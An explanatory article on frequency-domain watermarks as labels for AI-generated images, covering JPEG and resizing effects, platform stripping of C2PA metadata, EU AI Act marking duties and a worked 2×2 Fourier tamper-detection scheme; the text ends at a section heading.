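# Fragile and robust frequency-domain watermarks as labels for AI-generated images

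## Fragile, semi-fragile and robust watermarks in the frequency domain

A digital watermark is a small, deliberate change to an image, sound recording or video that carries hidden information. Viewers of a watermarked image should not notice the change, but a program with the right key or procedure can read the information. Early uses included copyright, where the mark identifies an owner or the buyer of a particular copy, and authentication, where it helps a recipient check that nobody has altered a photograph or a military map. Companies that run AI image generators have since begun using watermarks so that platforms and readers can recognise synthetic images.

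Many watermarks are embedded in the frequency domain. A program rewrites the picture as a sum of waves, changes the strength of some of them, and converts the result back to pixels. Designers use this technique both for fragile marks, which must break at the slightest edit, and for robust marks, which must survive almost any change. The term "frequency-domain watermark" therefore does not specify what a mark can withstand.

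### Three kinds of mark and two jobs

A fragile watermark breaks under any change to the image, and the break reveals the change. A robust watermark stays readable after someone processes or edits the image. A semi-fragile watermark survives certain harmless operations, usually including JPEG compression, but breaks when someone edits the content.

*Semi-fragile Tamper Detection and Recovery based on Region Categorization* (2018) distinguishes the three types of watermark by the intention behind the changes they survive. Fragile marks break under both intentional and unintentional changes, robust marks survive both, and semi-fragile marks survive only unintentional ones. However, a detector receives only pixels, so it cannot determine whether a change was intentional. The paper classes cropping as an intentional attack, whereas Larkin, Fletcher and Hardy (2013), in *Tenacious tagging of images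 via Mellin monomials*, treat it as everyday editing that an image tag has to survive. Lin (2000), in *Watermarking and Digital Signature Techniques for Multimedia Authentication and Copyright Protection*, takes the more practical approach of classifying manipulations by method instead of purpose. Under this approach, the term "semi-fragile" means little unless the designer lists the operations the mark should survive.

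Lin also distinguishes several meanings of "authentic" as applied to images. The word can mean that nobody has changed the content (integrity), that the image comes from where it is supposed to come from (source), or that the picture shows something real. The label "made by this generator" identifies only the source, so someone may have edited the image since.

Someone checking for tampering expects a mark and treats a broken one as evidence, while someone checking for origin needs the mark intact, because an image with a broken mark looks the same as the many images that never carried one. Lin writes that fragile marks seldom miss a manipulation but usually fail under compression, raising false alarms on files that nobody has tampered with, while robust marks let both compressed files and malicious edits pass. A mark that is still readable after a face swap, for example, gives no sign of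 the swap. *FaceSigns* (2022) reports tests of two robust systems, HiDDeN and StegaStamp, in which neural networks hide and read the message. Neither could serve as a semi-fragile mark for exposing deepfakes.

### Pictures as sums of waves

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) turns a block of M × N pixel values f(x, y) into the same number of coefficients F(u, v):

F(u, v) = (1/√(MN)) · Σ f(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/M + vy/N)), summed over all pixels.

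Here u and v count how many full waves fit across and down the block. For example, every row of a 4 × 4 pixel block might have the grey values 130, 140, 100, 100. Because the rows are identical, every coefficient that describes vertical change is zero, which leaves four. The table also gives the values from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is related to the DFT but uses only cosines and yields only real numbers.

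| u | DFT coefficient | Magnitude | Phase | DCT coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 470 | 470 | 0° | 470 |
| 1 | 30 − 40i | 50 | −53° | 60.8 |
| 2 | −10 | 10 | 180° | −10 |
| 3 | 30 + 40i | 50 | 53° | −36.0 |

The coefficient at u = 0 measures average brightness. In the DFT, u = 1 is a single slow wave across the block, and u = 2 alternates between light and dark from pixel to pixel, which is the highest frequency that four pixels can represent; u = 3 mirrors u = 1 and adds no new information. The DCT's frequencies increase in steps of half a wave, so its last coefficient has the highest frequency. Low frequencies carry a picture's broad shading, and high frequencies carry its fine detail and sharp edges. In this block, the average accounts for about 98% of the energy (the sum of the squared values), and ordinary photographs show a similar concentration because neighbouring pixels tend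 to resemble each other.

Magnitude is the strength of a wave and phase is its position. If the columns shift one place to the right and the last one wraps round to the front, the row becomes 100, 130, 140, 100 and the coefficient at u = 1 becomes −40 − 30i. Its magnitude is still 50, but its phase has changed by 90 degrees. A mark in the magnitudes can therefore survive such a shift, and some whole-image schemes extend this approach to rotation and scaling.

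A designer has to choose how much of the image to transform at once. A 512 × 512 image contains 4,096 blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and changing one coefficient in a block affects only that block's 64 pixels. Damaged watermark bits therefore show where the image was altered, which a tamper detector needs, but the watermark reader must divide the image along the same grid as the embedder. Transforming the whole image avoids this requirement, but each of the 262,144 coefficients depends on every pixel, so a local edit changes all of them slightly and leaves little trace of where it happened. Lin uses 8 × 8 cosine blocks to detect tampering and a Fourier transform of the whole image for a mark that has to survive printing and scanning.

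### Two ways to hide a bit

The simplest rule writes a coefficient as a whole number in binary and replaces its last digit with the bit to hide. For example, hiding a 0 in 61 (binary 111101) changes it to 60, while hiding a 1 leaves it unchanged. The image hardly changes, but any disturbance that moves the coefficient by one unit flips the hidden bit. Using a digit further to the left can let the bit survive larger changes, but the margin is uneven if the digits below it stay as they were. For example, 56 and 59 both have a 0 in the third digit from the right, which is worth 4, but adding 1 to 59 gives 60 and turns that 0 into a 1.

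The other rule rounds the coefficient to an even multiple of a fixed step for a 0 and to an odd multiple for a 1. *Multiple Watermarking Algorithm Based on Spread Transform Dither Modulation* (2016) gives this as an example of quantisation index modulation (QIM), a family of methods that Chen and Wornell introduced in *Quantization Index Modulation* (2001). With a step of 10, a coefficient of 61 goes to 60 for a 0 and to 70 for a 1. The watermark reader does not need the original image. It rounds the coefficient it receives to the nearest multiple of 10 and checks whether the result is an even or odd multiple. If 70 arrives as 66 or 74, the reader still gets a 1, but if it arrives as 76, the reader rounds it to 80 and gets a 0.

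A bit therefore survives any disturbance smaller than half the step. (*A Lattice-Based Embedding Method for Reversible Audio Watermarking* (2022) has the same limit as a quarter of Δ, because Δ there is the distance between two values that carry the same bit, which makes two steps in the example above.)

Low-bit replacement, like QIM, is a form of quantisation, as Chen and Wornell (2001) point out in *Quantization Index Modulation Methods for Digital Watermarking and Information Embedding of Multimedia*. Overwriting the last binary digit of a whole number amounts to a step of 1, and the same can be done with a larger step by first rounding to a multiple of the step and then overwriting the last binary digit of the multiplier. But QIM changes the picture less on average. Take a coefficient of 56, a step of 10 and a bit of 1. QIM moves the coefficient to the nearest odd multiple, 50. Low-bit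 replacement first rounds 56 to 6 × 10, then changes 6 (binary 110) to 7 (111), and ends at 70. Both results tolerate a disturbance of just under 5, but QIM changes the coefficient by 6 and low-bit replacement changes it by 14. For a step q, the average squared change is q²/3 under QIM and 7q²/12 under low-bit replacement, a ratio of 4 to 7, which is the 2.43 decibel difference that Chen and Wornell report.

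The terms QIM and low-bit replacement are used loosely in practice. *An adaptive algorithm for embedding information into compressed JPEG images* (2020) calls its formula QIM, but the formula keeps the coefficient in the same interval whichever bit is embedded, which makes it low-bit replacement by Chen and Wornell's definition. The paper describes a trade-off that holds for both methods. A larger step makes the mark resist more distortion, but also makes it easier to detect with statistical tests and sometimes with the naked eye. Doubling the step doubles the distortion the mark can tolerate and quadruples the average squared change to the coefficients.

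Whichever transform is used, a value tolerates a disturbance of just under half the step size. A plain pixel value rounded to an even or odd multiple of 10 tolerates just under 5 grey levels, and a Fourier coefficient with a step of 1 tolerates just under half a unit. The DFT and DCT, scaled as above, also don't shrink the disturbance, because they preserve total energy. In the example, the squares of the sixteen pixels add up to 226,000, as do the squares of the coefficients in either transform. Geometrically, each transform is a rotation of the coordinate system. Chen and Wornell compare three ways to hide one bit in a pair of samples, one directly and two after such a rotation, with the step sizes set so that the distance between values for 0 and values for 1 stays the same. All three tolerate the same bounded disturbance at the same average distortion.

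They do find a difference for random noise. When the whole embedding goes into one rotated coordinate, fewer directions of disturbance cause an error, so errors are less likely. The transform also matters because real image processing disturbs some frequencies far more than others.

Another family of marks, called spread spectrum, gets its strength from the number of pixels it covers instead of a large step. The embedder adds a faint noise-like pattern across the image, and the detector measures how well the received image correlates with that pattern. Larkin and colleagues explain that this works because correlation multiplies the pattern by the number of pixels, but the noise only by the square root of that number. For a 512 × 512 image the factors are 262,144 and 512, so a pattern hundreds of times weaker than the pixel values can remain detectable.

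### What JPEG and resizing do to a coefficient

JPEG compression is the usual threat to any hidden bit. The JPEG standard (CCITT, 1992) leaves some choices open, but most software follows the same sequence of steps.

The encoder usually starts by converting red, green and blue into one brightness channel, the luminance, and two colour channels, although the standard leaves the choice of colour space to the application. This conversion mixes any marks that an embedder wrote into red, green and blue separately. Next, the encoder usually reduces the resolution of the colour channels, often by keeping only one colour value for every 2 × 2 pixels, since people see fine detail mainly in brightness. Larkin and colleagues typically put their mark in the luminance, which is often compressed less severely and survives conversion to black and white.

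The encoder then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 samples and computes 64 DCT coefficients for each block. Most of the loss occurs in the next step, quantisation, when the encoder divides each coefficient by its own step from a table of 64 and rounds the result to a whole number. CCITT specifies no default table, so two programs may use different steps for "quality 75". In the table that Lin prints for quality 50, the luminance steps range from 10 at low frequencies to 121 at high ones. Lin's scaling formula halves these steps at quality 75 and cuts them to a fifth at quality 90. Finally, the encoder packs the whole numbers into the file without further loss.

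To display the image, a decoder multiplies each number by its step, reverses the DCT, rounds to whole pixel values and clips any outside 0 to 255. *Robust Steganography with Boundary-Preserving Overflow Alleviation and Adaptive Error Correction* (2024) counts this rounding and clipping, along with quantisation, among the operations in JPEG recompression. Lin found that Photoshop and other popular programs also round at intermediate stages to save computation.

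Whether a hidden bit survives JPEG compression depends on how the watermark's step compares with JPEG's step for the same coefficient. Suppose the watermark uses a step of 20 and has moved a coefficient to 60, an odd multiple. A JPEG step of 10 shifts any coefficient by at most 5, so the bit survives. A JPEG step of 40 rounds 60 to 80, an even multiple, which flips the bit. Lin proves that, in general, if quantisation is the only disturbance, the reader can recover the coefficient exactly as long as the JPEG step is no larger than the watermark's.

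Low-order bits are easily lost under this rule. At quality 75 the first luminance coefficient in each block has a step of 8, so every output value is a multiple of 8 and its last three binary digits are zeros, regardless of what an embedder wrote there. Rounding to whole pixel values can flip bits even before compression. If the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, they disturb each coefficient with a standard deviation of about 0.29. A bit embedded with a step of 1 tolerates an error of up to 0.5, so roughly one bit in twelve flips unless the embedder corrects for it.

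Resizing causes a different kind of failure by misaligning the blocks. When an image is shrunk by 10%, each old block of 8 × 8 pixels covers only 7.2 × 7.2 pixels. A reader that divides the new image into 8 × 8 blocks therefore gets pieces of several old blocks in each one. The two grids line up only once every 72 pixels, and even there the new block includes parts of neighbouring old blocks. A larger step does not help, because the reader no longer measures the coefficients that the embedder changed. After a simple crop, a reader could try all 64 possible positions of an 8 × 8 grid, but after resizing it must also find the scale. This matters for labels on AI images because online platforms commonly resize and recompress uploads.

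Marks without a block grid can lose alignment too. Larkin and colleagues calculate that stretching a 512 × 512 image by 1% in one direction cuts the correlation peak of a pseudo-random noise mark by 80%. This stretch moves pixels at the far edge by only about five places. They add that most published watermarking methods fail under scaling, rotation and especially cropping.

### Measuring quality and errors

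Watermarking papers usually measure how closely a marked image matches the original by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 255, PSNR equals 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE) decibels, where MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. A higher PSNR means a closer match. *Image Authentication Technique in Frequency Domain based on Discrete Fourier Transformation* (Ghoshal and Mandal, 2012) reports an average MSE of 11.48 and a PSNR of 37.54 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 3.4 grey levels per pixel. PSNR measured on a freshly marked image does not indicate whether the watermark's bits will survive.

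The usual measure of a watermark's survival is the bit error rate, the share of hidden bits that the decoder gets wrong. Eight errors in a 64-bit message give a rate of 12.5%. The worst case is 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

The false positive rate is the share of unmarked images that a detector wrongly reports as marked. Suppose a detector looks for a specific 64-bit message and accepts an image if at least 56 bits match. If the bits it reads from unmarked images are as random as coin tosses, about 3 in 10 billion of those images will pass. Allowing more mismatched bits lets the detector recognize more damaged marks but also raises the false positive rate, so a robustness figure means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

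### The claim that frequency-domain marks are robust by nature

Every frequency-domain mark has an equivalent pattern of pixel changes, so embedding in the frequency domain does not in itself make a mark robust. In the 4 × 4 block above, raising the DCT coefficient at u = 1 by 10 adds about 3.3, 1.4, −1.4 and −3.3 to the four columns. Adding those numbers directly to the pixels would produce the same image, and JPEG would treat it in the same way. Watermarking papers often treat the frequency domain as inherently robust. Larkin and colleagues trace one version of this view to a remark by Johnson and Katzenbeisser that embedding there *can* be much more robust than embedding in the time domain (for images, the pixels). Readers have often taken this to mean that the mark exists in only one of the two domains.

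Embedding a watermark in the frequency domain can help it survive JPEG compression. JPEG uses smaller quantization steps for low frequencies than for high ones, so a designer can place the mark in coefficients that compression changes little. The benefit depends on choosing those coefficients and using a large enough embedding step, and a frequency-domain method may do neither. Ghoshal and Mandal replace low-order bits in the Fourier coefficients of 2 × 2 blocks to authenticate images. Lin shapes the Fourier magnitudes of a whole image so that the mark survives rotation and scaling. Both methods use the same transform, but their marks differ in what they can withstand because of the block size, the embedding rule and the strength of the change.

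## What a label on a synthetic image has to survive

How much a label must withstand depends on where the image goes after generation. Many images go next to social media platforms, which shrink and compress uploads to save storage and fit their pages.

### Twenty images on three platforms

Ghorbanpour, Arab and Hefeeda (2025), in *RDIAS*, tested what this processing does to a label. They attached C2PA metadata, a signed record of an image's origin, to 20 images and confirmed with C2PA's own tools that every record was valid. They then uploaded the images to Facebook, X and Instagram and downloaded them again shortly afterwards without editing them. All 20 images failed verification after download from each platform.

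The platforms had removed the metadata from every file. The researchers had kept local copies of the records, to simulate a publisher storing them on a secure server, but verification failed with the copies too because the platforms had also changed the images.

| Platform | Limit on the longer side | Total size of the 20 images | Share of original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before upload | – | 99.5 MB | 100% |
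| Facebook | Above 2,048 pixels, reduced to 2,048 | 17.7 MB | 18% |
| X | Above 4,096 pixels, reduced to 4,096 | 12.3 MB | 12% |
| Instagram | Between 1,080 and 2,160 pixels, reduced to 1,080; above 2,160, reduced to 2,160 | 4.9 MB | 5% |

X allows twice as many pixels per side as Facebook but returned smaller files, so a generous pixel limit doesn't imply gentle compression.

Facebook converts all uploads to JPEG at a quality between 70 and 90, depending on the size of the image. With the table and scaling formula that Lin gives, the luminance steps would run from 6 to about 73 at quality 70 and from 2 to 24 at quality 90. Facebook may use a different table, but these figures give an idea of the scale. A bit hidden with a step of 1 is unlikely to survive this compression, but one hidden in a low-frequency coefficient with a step of 10 or 20 usually should, if nothing else happens to the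 image.

Platforms often resize images as well as recompress them. Facebook shrinks an image 3,000 pixels wide to 2,048 pixels, so a block of 8 × 8 pixels becomes about 5.5 × 5.5. Instagram reduces the same image to 2,160 pixels, and X doesn't resize it. An image 2,000 pixels wide keeps its size on Facebook and X, but Instagram cuts it to 1,080, half the width it gives the larger image. If it isn't known which platforms an image passed through, a watermark reader can't rely on any particular scale. Only small images avoid this problem. A square image of 1,024 pixels a side is below all three platforms' limits, so its watermark only has to survive recompression.

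Although twenty images is a small sample, a larger one would probably have given much the same result, because every image failed and the failures came from routine processing. The settings are less dependable, since a platform can change them at any time.

### Why C2PA metadata fails after an upload

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the industry group behind the standard. Its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, two of the three platforms that removed the metadata in the test.

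The records, which the coalition calls Content Credentials, can identify the camera that took a picture, the software that edited it or the AI system that generated it. Nobody without the signing key can alter a record undetected, but anyone can delete it, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. The records are therefore tamper-evident, although a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database describes them as tamperproof.

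Each record also contains a hash, a short number that a program computes from the image data. To verify an image, the recipient's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. A cryptographic hash gives an unrelated number if even one bit of the input changes. Suppose JPEG compression changes a row of grey values from 130, 140, 100, 100 to 131, 140, 99, 100. No viewer would see the difference, but the hashes would no longer match. The comparison can't distinguish this row from one that shows a different scene, because it only shows whether the hashes match.

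This makes a C2PA hash even stricter than most fragile watermarks. In the platform test, it correctly detected that the downloaded images contained different data. But that result doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an AI system made a picture.

Without the hash, which ties a record to one particular image, anyone could take the record of a genuine photograph and attach it to a synthetic one. A platform could preserve the link by signing a new record for the converted file, but none of the three did. Ghorbanpour and colleagues conclude that C2PA works on publishers' own websites, where the metadata stays in place and the publisher knows in advance how the site will process an image, but that such sites are a tiny fraction of the places where images circulate. Their system, RDIAS, hides its authentication data in the pixels instead.

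### Labels on platforms in 2026

More recent evidence concerns whether platforms tell users that an image is synthetic. A platform can read the metadata at upload, display a label and still remove the metadata from the file. The label then disappears when someone downloads the image and posts it elsewhere.

For an audit in March 2026, the online publication Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the items, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's previous audit in October 2025, and Google was adding C2PA metadata to its tools' output more consistently.

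So platforms have begun to use the metadata more, but the audit measured labels, not the state of the files afterwards. It therefore doesn't overturn the finding that downloaded images lack their records. It also didn't cover Facebook or X.

A mark can survive processing and still fail as a label if the platform doesn't check for it. Meta's image generator records the origin of its images in an older metadata field that IPTC defined, while OpenAI and Google use C2PA. Instagram recognised some of the Meta images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, although nothing had damaged the mark. IPTC infers that these platforms don't check the older field.

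### The legal duty to mark

Marking was voluntary until recently. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to ensure that the output of systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Under the Act, feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art, so what counts as robust enough can change as the technology improves.

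The European Commission (2026) set out the scope of the duty in guidelines published in July. The duty covers photographs that an AI system has substantially altered as well as wholly synthetic images. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt, as are systems that don't substantially change what the user put in. The guidelines also exempt icon-sized graphics and intermediate images in a closed production process, such as filmmaking, provided that the provider marks the final result. Even if every provider obeys the law, a missing mark therefore doesn't prove that no AI system was used to make or edit the image.

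As well as marking its images, a provider has a duty to make available a way to detect each kind of mark. A watermark that only the provider could read would fail this requirement, however robust it was.

Article 50(2) took effect on 2 August 2026. In Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were already on the market before 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The duty applies to systems on the EU market, but it also has effects elsewhere. For example, Uko (2026) reports in *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* that Anthropic now adds invisible watermarks and signed metadata worldwide.

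The article does not require platforms to preserve marks in the images their users upload. A different paragraph, Article 50(4), requires organisations that use AI systems to disclose deepfakes visibly.

### What the Code of Practice requires of marks

The Act doesn't specify any marking technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which six independent experts drafted for the EU's AI Office, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the part on marking, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the image-model developer Black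 Forest Labs.

Because no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements, the Code generally requires two layers. The first is digitally signed, time-stamped metadata that records whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The Code names no product, but IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that fits the description. The second is an imperceptible watermark that is hard to separate from the content. A provider can add it to the finished image or build it into the generation process. A provider may also keep a database of its outputs or of fingerprints computed from them, but may not rely on that alone.

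Bontcheva and colleagues list the ordinary processing that the marks must withstand. The right-hand column of the table below shows how the mechanisms from the previous section apply to a watermark in 8 × 8 blocks.

| Kind of processing | Examples for images | Effect on bits in 8 × 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in place | Recompression, filtering, noise, screenshots, a new file format | Coefficients shift, and a bit survives if its step is large enough |
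| Loss of alignment | Cropping, scaling, rotation, mirroring, a new aspect ratio | The reader measures the wrong blocks |
| Analogue copying | Printing and scanning, filming a screen | Coefficients shift and the blocks lose alignment |

Detection must also work after local edits. The Code gives the example of a user who blurs faces for privacy before submitting an image to the detector. A tamper-detection scheme should report such an edit, but a label must stay readable after it.

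Providers also have to consider deliberate attacks. An attacker may remove a mark, alter it, or have an AI model regenerate the image so that the mark disappears. An attacker may also copy a mark from a synthetic image onto a real photograph, which would let them discredit genuine evidence. A mark needs some protection against this kind of forgery. Durability alone makes the problem worse, because the forged label will be durable too.

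The requirements apply to the layers together, so if a platform removes the metadata, a provider can still comply as long as the watermark remains readable. In practice, the watermark has to remain readable after the image passes through Facebook, X or Instagram. The Code requires signatories to preserve metadata on images that users feed into their AI systems, and to forbid users to remove it, but signatories that run a platform or search engine are only "encouraged" to preserve it there.

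The robustness measure sets no minimum JPEG quality or crop size. Providers have to demonstrate low error rates on both marked images and other content, so false positives count too, but the Code sets no maximum. The platform test allows a more concrete standard, at least for ordinary sharing. A mark should remain readable after the image is shrunk to half its width and then compressed as a JPEG at quality 70. A mark that fails this test can't label images on the largest platforms. Marks also have to survive cropping, rotation and screenshots, which this test doesn't cover.

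Finally, someone has to be able to read the mark. The Code requires signatories to offer free detectors, though small providers may charge for heavy use. IPTC notes that a fact-checker currently has to upload an image to each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier, for instance with a shared detector or a public signpost in the image showing which detector to use.

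### Objections to the duty

Mike Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argues that the Act addresses a threat that never really materialised. He says people have correctly identified most AI-modified content, and the larger problem is that people caught misbehaving on real video claim it is a deepfake. He expects opponents of AI to use the new detectors to accuse anyone who has used the technology at all, because a watermark shows only whether AI was used and doesn't distinguish between very different uses.

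Masnick writes mainly about text, and he accepts that deepfakes could still become a problem. The Commission also intends the duty to do more than stop deepfakes: it should let people verify where content comes from. The exemption for standard editing removes some of the cases that worry Masnick about a yes-or-no label, and the Code encourages providers to record what the AI system did to an image, such as removing an object. But these details are optional and belong in the metadata, so after an upload to Instagram the watermark may survive without them. Unless the watermark also carries the details, Masnick's objection holds for images on social media too.

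People who want to deceive can also use tools that add no marks, as Indicator mentions alongside its audit. The duty can't do much about them, but it does help with synthetic images that were made without any intent to deceive and mislead people later, when they circulate without their original caption. The effect of unmarked tools depends on their share of all synthetic images, as the calculation below illustrates.

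IPTC states that no technical solution currently meets all four criteria. The Code says much the same about single techniques and calls for combining two. The Act requires robustness only as far as it is technically feasible. This answers the complaint that the law unfairly asks providers for something nobody can deliver, but it also lets a company whose marks fail argue that nobody else's would have survived either. An authority will find that hard to disprove without agreed benchmarks, which the Code still lists as work to be done.

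Given the platform test, the most serious gap is that the duty falls on the companies that make images and not on those that distribute them. The Code's drafters acknowledge that they can't guarantee compliance further down the line. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its audit showed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Brendan Quinn, managing director of IPTC, said that platforms could implement C2PA tomorrow if they wanted to. If Quinn is right, stripped metadata is a matter of policy, and a rule for platforms could fix much of it. Robust watermarks would still be needed for screenshots and for platforms outside the rule's reach.

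### Broken seals and lost labels

The same damage has different consequences for a tamper-detection mark and for a label. Suppose a news agency puts a fragile watermark in all its photographs, and a newspaper downloads 1,000 of them from a platform that has recompressed them. Someone has edited ten. Recompression has broken all 1,000 watermarks, so the check raises 1,000 alarms, of which 990 are false. The check can't pick out the edited photographs, but the newspaper expected a watermark in every one, so it knows that something is wrong and can ask the agency for the originals.

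People don't expect every picture to carry a label, so a synthetic image that has lost its label passes for an ordinary photograph, and the missing label gives no one a reason to look further.

An example with invented shares illustrates how much can still be inferred from a missing label. Assume that 30% of the images on a platform are synthetic, that providers marked 80% of those, and that the detector never reports a mark on an unmarked image. Of 1,000 images, 700 are real and 300 are synthetic, and 240 of the synthetic images originally had a mark.

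| Marks that survive | Synthetic images with a readable mark | Synthetic images without one | Real images | Chance that an unmarked image is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 240 | 60 | 700 | 8% |
| 95% | 228 | 72 | 700 | 9% |
| 50% | 120 | 180 | 700 | 20% |
| 0% | 0 | 300 | 700 | 30% |

In the second row, 772 images have no readable mark and 72 of them, about 9%, are synthetic. In the last row, the chance that an image with no readable mark is synthetic is 30%, the same as before anyone ran the detector, so the missing mark gives no information. A fragile mark that always breaks on upload produces this result, even though the detector flags no real images as synthetic.

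In general, if p is the share of synthetic images, m the share of those that providers marked and s the share of marks that survive, the chance that an unmarked image is synthetic is

p(1 − ms) / (1 − pms).

Coverage and survival matter only through their product, ms. A watermark that always survives but covers 80% of synthetic images is therefore as informative as one that covers all of them and survives 80% of the time. Tools that add no marks matter so much because, with 80% coverage, even an indestructible watermark can't bring the chance that an unmarked image is synthetic below 8%. If coverage rose to 95% and 95% of the marks survived, that chance would fall to 4%.

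These averages understate the chance that an unmarked image is synthetic in the cases that matter most. People who set out to deceive are more likely to choose a tool that adds no mark or to remove the mark, so the chance may be far higher among suspicious pictures of, say, an election candidate than among holiday snaps.

A readable mark is much stronger evidence than a missing one, but only if false positives are rare. If the detector wrongly reported a mark on 1% of real images, it would label 7 of the 700 photographs. If half the marks survived, those 7 would be about 6% of the 127 labelled images, and if no marks survived, they would be the only labelled images.

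## A 2 × 2 Fourier scheme for detecting tampering

Ghoshal and Mandal designed their scheme in 2012 to authenticate images and carry secret messages, not to label AI-generated images. It is one of the simplest ways to hide authentication bits in blocks of Fourier coefficients. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand, so readers can work out how compression and resizing would affect the bits.

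### How the scheme hides its bits

The embedder cuts a greyscale image into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and applies the DFT to each block. In a block this small, every wave in the DFT formula takes only the values +1 and −1, so the imaginary parts vanish and all four coefficients are real. If the top row holds pixels a and b and the bottom row holds c and d, the coefficients are:

F(0,0) = (a + b + c + d)/2

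F(0,1) = (a − b + c − d)/2

F(1,0) = (a + b − c − d)/2

F(1,1) = (a − b − c + d)/2

The paper's example block has 15 and 36 in the top row and 17 and 20 in the bottom row. Its Fourier coefficients are 44, −12, 7 and −9. The first is twice the block's average brightness, and the others measure the differences between the two columns, the two rows and the two diagonals.

A DCT of the same 2 × 2 block gives the same four numbers, because the two transforms are identical at this size. Ghoshal and Mandal report that their algorithm performs better than DCT-based watermarking, but the choice of transform can't be the reason.

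The embedder writes no message bits into the first coefficient. In each of the other three, it replaces three binary digits with message bits and keeps the sign. The paper's description allows any three of the five lowest digits, which are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, while its experiments use three of the lowest four.

The paper's sample message is "SACHIN", whose first nine bits are 010100110. The table shows these bits hidden in the example block, using the three lowest positions for simplicity.

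| Coefficient | Size in binary | Bits to hide | After replacement | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 1100 | 010 | −10 | −10 |
| 7 | 0111 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| −9 | 1001 | 110 | −14 | −6 |

The last column shows what the paper calls a control technique, in which the embedder may change digits that carry no message if this brings the coefficient closer to its old value. In binary, both 14 and 6 end in 110, but 6 is closer to 9. The inverse DFT of 44, −10, 4 and −6 gives the pixels 16, 32, 18 and 22, and no pixel has changed by more than 4 grey levels.

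The new pixels are whole numbers only if the four coefficients add up to an even number. If the last three bits had been 111, the fourth coefficient would have become −7 and the pixels 15.5, 32.5, 18.5 and 21.5. The embedder then adds 1 to the first coefficient, which raises every pixel by a half and gives 16, 33, 19 and 22. It also adds 1 to the first coefficient, repeatedly if necessary, when a pixel is negative. When a pixel exceeds 255, the embedder repeatedly subtracts 2 from the first coefficient until the pixel is back in range.

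This readjustment doesn't work for every block. Suppose the left column is black (0), the right column is white (255) and all nine message bits are 1. The new pixels are 7 and 255 in the top row and −7 and 255 in the bottom row. They span 262 grey levels, and changing the first coefficient shifts all four pixels equally, so no value of it will fit them between 0 and 255. The paper's abstract mentions that other coefficients sometimes need adjusting, but its algorithm gives no rule for doing so.

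*A Two Dimensional Discrete Fourier Transform Based Secret Data Embedding* (Mandal and Ghosal, 2012) describes a closely related scheme for colour images that avoids the problem. Before embedding, the scheme moves extreme pixel values inwards, to between 16 and 240 in red and blue and between 8 and 248 in green. It removes fractions by flipping the lowest digit of the first coefficient.

### Extraction and the digest

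To read the message, a program divides the received image into the same 2 × 2 blocks, applies the DFT and collects the digits at the agreed positions. It doesn't need the original image. The embedder has also hidden a 128-bit digest, a short number computed from the message, and 32 bits that give the message's dimensions. The program computes a new digest from the extracted message and compares it with the hidden one. If they match, it declares the image authorised.

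Ghoshal and Mandal hide 73,728 bytes in a 512 × 512 image, or nine bits in each of its 65,536 blocks. The hidden message in their experiments is a 270 × 270 pixel picture of the Earth. The PSNR ranges from 37.31 to 37.75 decibels over four test images and averages 37.54. For comparison, they list three earlier schemes that hide 3,840 bytes at about 30 to 31 decibels.

The scheme embeds a lot of data with little visible damage. But the paper wrongly treats a high PSNR as a sign of a low bit error rate. It also criticizes one of the earlier schemes for failing to recover its whole message at low compression factors, but reports no compression or resizing test of its own.

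### Edits that pass the check

The digest covers only the hidden message, not the picture that carries it, so it does not detect edits that leave the message bits unchanged. Such edits are easy to make. For example, adding 100 to every pixel of the marked block above changes the pixels to 116, 132, 118 and 122. The first coefficient rises from 44 to 244, the others stay at −10, 4 and −6, and the reader extracts the same nine bits.

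An editor can therefore set the brightness of each block freely, as long as the pixels stay between 0 and 255. The block averages form a half-size copy of the image, so the editor can paint a different picture over the old one. Some of the old picture's fine texture would remain, but the digest would still match.

The paper also doesn't describe a secret key, so anyone who knows the digit positions can extract the message, change the picture freely and write the message back. *A Review of Fragile Image Watermarks* (Lin and Delp, 2001) lists this among known attacks on fragile marks. (This is Eugene Lin, not the author of the 2000 work on authentication and copyright protection.) It also describes a scheme by P. Wong that closes both gaps by computing its digest from the image, its dimensions and a marking key.

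Most people who alter an image don't know that it contains a mark, and Lin and Delp think this kind of blind modification may be the most common attack on a fragile mark. The 2 × 2 scheme would usually detect it, because ordinary retouching changes the differences between neighbouring pixels.

### Bit errors after JPEG compression

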